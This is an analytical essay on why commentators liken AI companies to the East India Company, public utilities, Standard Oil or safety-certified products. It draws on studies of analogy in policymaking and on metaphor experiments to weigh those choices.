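Some commentators choose surprising precedents. Hovenkamp is a leading antitrust scholar, but his *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) passes over the famous monopolies and compares AI with building materials and electrical products, which have to meet safety standards set in advance. Bryson, a computer scientist, answers yes in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (2026) and wants a new treaty organization to coordinate their regulation across borders. The programmer Greg Wilson chose Standard Oil in *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil*, published on Third Bit. The journalist Karen Hao, author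 of *Empire of AI*, discussed OpenAI's similarities to the East India Company on a Goalhanger podcast.

| Commentator | Date | Precedent | Remedy | Profession or interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Dalrymple | August 2026 | East India Company | Laws to curb corporate power | Historian of the Company |
| Karen Hao | Summer 2026 | East India Company | Popular resistance | Technology journalist |
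| Ganesh Sitaraman | October 2026 | Public utilities | Utility rules suited to each part of the industry | Utility-law scholar |
| Joanna Bryson | May 2026 | Public utilities | A treaty organization | Computer scientist |
| Sam Altman | March 2026 | Electricity and water | More capacity, sold by the meter | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Greg Wilson | April 2026 | Standard Oil | Stronger antitrust law (implied) | Programmer |
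| Herbert Hovenkamp | September 2026 | Building and electrical standards | Safety standards set in advance | Antitrust scholar |
| Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders | August 2026 | National laboratories and public utilities | Public ownership if investors give up | Security expert and data scientist |
| Adam Thierer | 2026 | Airline regulation and protected communications monopolies, as warnings | No special government control | Analyst at a free-market think tank |

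Nobody in the table chose defense contractors. Few people want OpenAI to become like Lockheed Martin, so few campaigners use the comparison. Dubach and others do make it, but mainly as a forecast. Similarly, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalization has already begun, through equity stakes, dependence on government purchases and export controls.

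### Remedies, training and facts

People may start with a remedy and then look for a case that supports it. Schneier and Sanders kept the goal of public control while changing their precedents. They had been arguing for publicly built AI since 2023, three years before they proposed turning failed AI companies into national laboratories. By late November 2026, Anthropic had gone public instead of collapsing, and they had a different proposal. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026), they want Democrats to curb the largest technology companies, build AI that works for everyone and let people decide where it is used. Their examples now include a Massachusetts policy on data centers and a British project whose developer secured more than £200 million in public guarantees, then backtracked on promises to use renewable energy.

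In his essay, which DT Next reprinted as *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*, Dalrymple also cites China's crackdown on the technology company Alibaba. He presents it alongside the British Parliament as proof that states can master corporations, although Victorian Britain and the Chinese Communist Party have little else in common.

Thierer and Sitaraman draw opposite lessons from the airline industry. In his R Street Institute essay, Thierer tells how President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. Sitaraman's 2023 book blames the resulting deregulation for making flying miserable.

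Commentators' expertise explains some of their choices just as well as their politics does. Dalrymple is a historian of the East India Company, and Sitaraman helped write the first new legal textbook on utilities in a generation. Thierer published a history of AT&T's monopoly in 1994 that blamed the government for creating it. But he already opposed such regulation at the time, so we can't tell whether his expertise or his politics led him to choose the case.

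Hovenkamp is less of an exception than he looks, because antitrust lawyers know a lot about safety standards. In 1980, for example, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code. A plastic-pipe maker sued under antitrust law and won in the Supreme Court in 1988. Schneier and Bryson are better exceptions, because people don't learn much about public utilities from working in computer security or computer science.

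The remaining explanation is that people choose the precedent that matches what they find most important about AI companies. Dalrymple's change of mind supports this, because the facts had changed but his training had not. In 2019 he wrote that modern companies, thankfully, had no private armies. In the 2026 essay he calls this "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age", because technology companies have since become important in war.

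Wilson's other posts are also good evidence that commentators choose a precedent to fit the feature they want to explain. In Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like a Company Town* and the comparisons that follow it, he uses the town George Pullman built for his railroad-car workers to explain why people can't leave a platform, fast-food franchises to explain its fees, and Scientology to explain how it collects personal secrets. His background can't account for the differences, since he made all three comparisons.

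Researchers could distinguish between the three explanations by telling several hundred randomly chosen people who write about AI that one developer was about to win 80 percent of the market, then seeing whether they change precedents. Writers who choose a precedent by comparing the companies' features should move toward Standard Oil, whatever their profession. Those who rely on their training should keep the precedent they know best. Those who start from a remedy should keep the remedy and change the precedent only if another now supports it better.

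Ten people, picked to cover many professions and precedents, can't settle the question. Editors also ask Dalrymple for essays because he knows the East India Company, so his training partly determines which of his opinions we get to read. I tentatively think the table best fits a mixture of explanations, in which training determines which cases come to mind and a preferred remedy or a striking fact determines which one a writer uses. It would be unsafe to generalize from this reading.

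### How officials used analogies

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong faced a similar problem in *Analogies at War* (1992), his study of the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Officials repeatedly compared Vietnam with the Korean War and with the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler. Skeptics thought the officials had chosen their policy first and then used history to justify it.

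Khong examined private memos and minutes, interviewed former officials, and found that they had used the analogies among themselves too, where there was no public to persuade. The Korean analogy helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation in Vietnam over much heavier bombing. A general wish to stop communism doesn't explain that choice. In Korea, the United States had saved the South but brought China into the war by advancing toward its border. Officials who had this in mind wanted to intervene in Vietnam without provoking China.

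This is stronger evidence than public speeches, though officials also use history to win arguments with each other. Experience seems to have influenced their choice of precedents. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had been responsible for East Asia at the State Department during the Korean War. George Ball, the leading dissenter, had worked as a lawyer for the French government and preferred to cite France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

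Khong argues that an analogy helps people define a situation, judge the stakes and find a response. It also helps them judge whether the response will work, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. So someone who compares Google with Standard Oil has already defined the problem as monopoly and has a remedy that a court has ordered before. They may not have checked whether customers can easily switch to another AI model.

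In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to list the likenesses and differences between two cases before relying on a comparison. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, American officials thought of the 1918 pandemic and decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and they stopped the program that December after some vaccinated people developed a rare form of paralysis.

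During the planning, a public health professor named Russell Alexander had asked what new information would make the officials change their minds. Neustadt and May recommend asking this about any decision based on an analogy. It would be a good question for the people in the table, because anyone who can't answer it has probably chosen the remedy before the precedent. Sitaraman might answer that he would see less need to regulate models if customers could change supplier in an afternoon, and Thierer might accept more regulation if only one developer survived.

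### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, surveys 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a black box, a nuclear weapon and the new electricity. Maas thinks such analogies affect policy at five stages: which technologies people develop, which effects scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and judges respond.

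His examples show how much can depend on a comparison. Comparing data to oil implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while comparing it to labor implies that the people who produce it have a claim to payment. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer therefore has a better chance of avoiding liability if a court compares the chatbot to a search engine than if it treats the chatbot as the author of its answers.

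Almost all of Maas's analogies describe the technology, whereas a comparison with AT&T or Standard Oil describes a company and its relation to the state. People often switch between the two kinds of analogy without noticing. AI could be as useful as electricity without OpenAI resembling an electric company. Electricity is also sold in batteries, and nobody regulates battery makers as utilities.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas thinks the choice of metaphor depends on which aspects of AI a person cares about or wishes to regulate. These are separate motives, since caring about an aspect fits the view that commentators choose precedents for their features, while wishing to regulate it is closer to starting with a remedy. Maas also writes that an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable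 when an analogy is used to describe AI, but a forecast based on one can be wrong.

### Do metaphors change people's minds?

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change which policies people favor comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. They gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city, which described crime as a beast in one version and a virus in the other. In one experiment, 71 percent of those who read "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus". Few people thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime statistics in the report. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report.

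Other researchers had trouble reproducing this. Gerard Steen, W. Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four experiments in 2014 and added a version of the report with no metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked participants for their preferences before they had read anything. Reading about crime made people more favorable to enforcement, but the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that people's views of the policy options had changed since the first study, and reported an effect after allowing for this. The effect is probably real in some conditions, but too fragile to support the idea that the choice of metaphor decides a debate.

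In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They grouped 11,790 usable answers into 20 common metaphors, such as a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. The metaphors became 41 percent warmer and 34 percent more humanlike over the period, on scales the researchers computed from the wording.

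Together with these measures, the metaphors explained about 21 percent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 percent of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. But nobody assigned the metaphors at random, so people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, much as a writer may choose Standard Oil because they already want to break up AI firms. The study also didn't measure support for particular policies.

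A direct test would give three groups the same article about an AI developer, with a comparison to AT&T for the first group, a comparison to Standard Oil for the second, and no comparison for the third. If precedents moved opinion as much as "beast" and "virus" did, about 130 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a difference of only five percentage points would take about 1,500 in each. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Even with a clear result, we would learn how readers respond to a precedent, but it would be harder to find out why a writer chose it.

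### Talk of empire

In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian calls comparisons between technology companies and empires "a rhetoric of shock" and thinks they add little to our understanding of the companies. Writers who use them tend to imagine a powerful center crushing everyone else, whereas real empires relied heavily on local rulers and merchants, who often profited. Technology companies also benefit many people, since more than half of Americans own shares in them, directly or through pensions and funds, and users enjoy the products.

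Slobodian also objects to a line Hao likes to use, "when people rise, empires fall". Empires have fallen for many reasons, and nation-states usually replaced them. If the comparison were accurate, he argues, the natural response would be for governments to build up their own technology together, as many poorer countries tried to do in the 1970s.

Parts of Dalrymple's essay deserve the criticism. He compares Nvidia's valuation of more than $5 trillion with Germany's annual output, which is about the same. But a valuation reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while annual output is what a country produces in one. The comparison makes Nvidia look like a state but doesn't measure its power.

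His Ukraine example is stronger. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to enable Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian drone attack. Like the East India Company's directors, a private owner made a decision about a war.

Slobodian concedes that talk of empire can bring people together against real harms, such as pollution from data centers. A better defense of Dalrymple is that a warning need not be a forecast. But someone who warns about corporate power should be able to explain how a company would gain that power, just as a doctor who warns about smoking can explain how it causes cancer.

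Dalrymple's best example is the rescue of the East India Company in 1773. He argues that once the Company was too important to fail, Parliament began to pass laws to keep it solvent, and one of them contributed to Britain's loss of its American colonies. A government could also start passing laws to protect an AI developer, even one that has no army and governs nobody. We could notice this early, because the government would have to lend the developer money or change the law to help it.

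### Executives and the charge of self-interest

AI executives tend to compare their products with useful things that people already trust. Altman compared AI to electricity again in September 2026. Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, replied that electricity comes with "a plethora of regulations and safety protocols". That is a fair reply to anyone who wants AI to be seen as important as a utility but does not want AI firms to take on a utility's duties.

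But the comparison isn't obviously good for OpenAI. *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026) describes Altman's view that the cost of intelligence will approach the cost of the electricity used to produce it. If competition lowered prices to match, OpenAI would have little left to pay for research.

Dario Amodei has preferred to compare AI to machines that can kill people. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, as cars and airplanes do. Neustadt and May's method of listing likenesses and differences helps in assessing such comparisons.

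| | Airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Can customers judge its safety themselves? | No | No |
| How long does a design stay in use? | Often decades | Often months |
| Can investigators usually explain a failure? | Yes | Often only in part |
| Does the maker know what customers will do with it? | Mostly | No |

The likeness supports testing by someone other than the customer. The differences suggest that regulators shouldn't copy the details, because certifying a new airliner takes years and an AI model would be out of date by then. Outside testing can also fail. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

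Critics suspect that executives choose these comparisons because large companies can afford the rules that come with them. The suspicion grew in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, Yildirim (2026) reports that Altman promptly supported him and OpenAI then revealed it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want those companies to design it. Hanley and Rao distrusted the companies' related request for an antitrust exemption, as did the Trump administration, which agrees with them on little else about AI.

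Executives have also said things that are hard to explain as salesmanship. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Rupar (2026) quotes Amodei as saying it has always been "very strange" that a private company is building this technology, and that the government and the public need a stake. Such remarks may earn goodwill, but they also encourage politicians to take control of the speakers' companies.

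Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in the same month as Altman that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalization by threatening office jobs while mistreating the military. Palantir sells to the military, so the warning suits its business, though it could still be correct.

Self-interest and sincerity often go together. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence for or against the Baptists' moral argument. An AI executive can have both moral and financial reasons for taking a position.

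Scholars have interests too. Mark A. Lemley, the Stanford professor who predicted that courts wouldn't break up Big Tech, is also a practicing lawyer whose clients have included generative AI companies and nearly every significant internet company, according to his ProMarket page. But he has argued, with Jacob Noti-Victor, that firms such as OpenAI and Amazon may be harming smaller competitors by paying for training material they could legally use for free. His clients are a reason to check his arguments carefully, though his prediction has held up so far.

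How executives act when a comparison works against their company is better evidence of why they chose it than a guess about their motives. When the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models out of service in June 2026, the company objected to the order but still supported giving officials the power to block unsafe models. Altman's comparison with utilities hasn't been tested in a similar way, because no regulator has yet tried to set OpenAI's prices.
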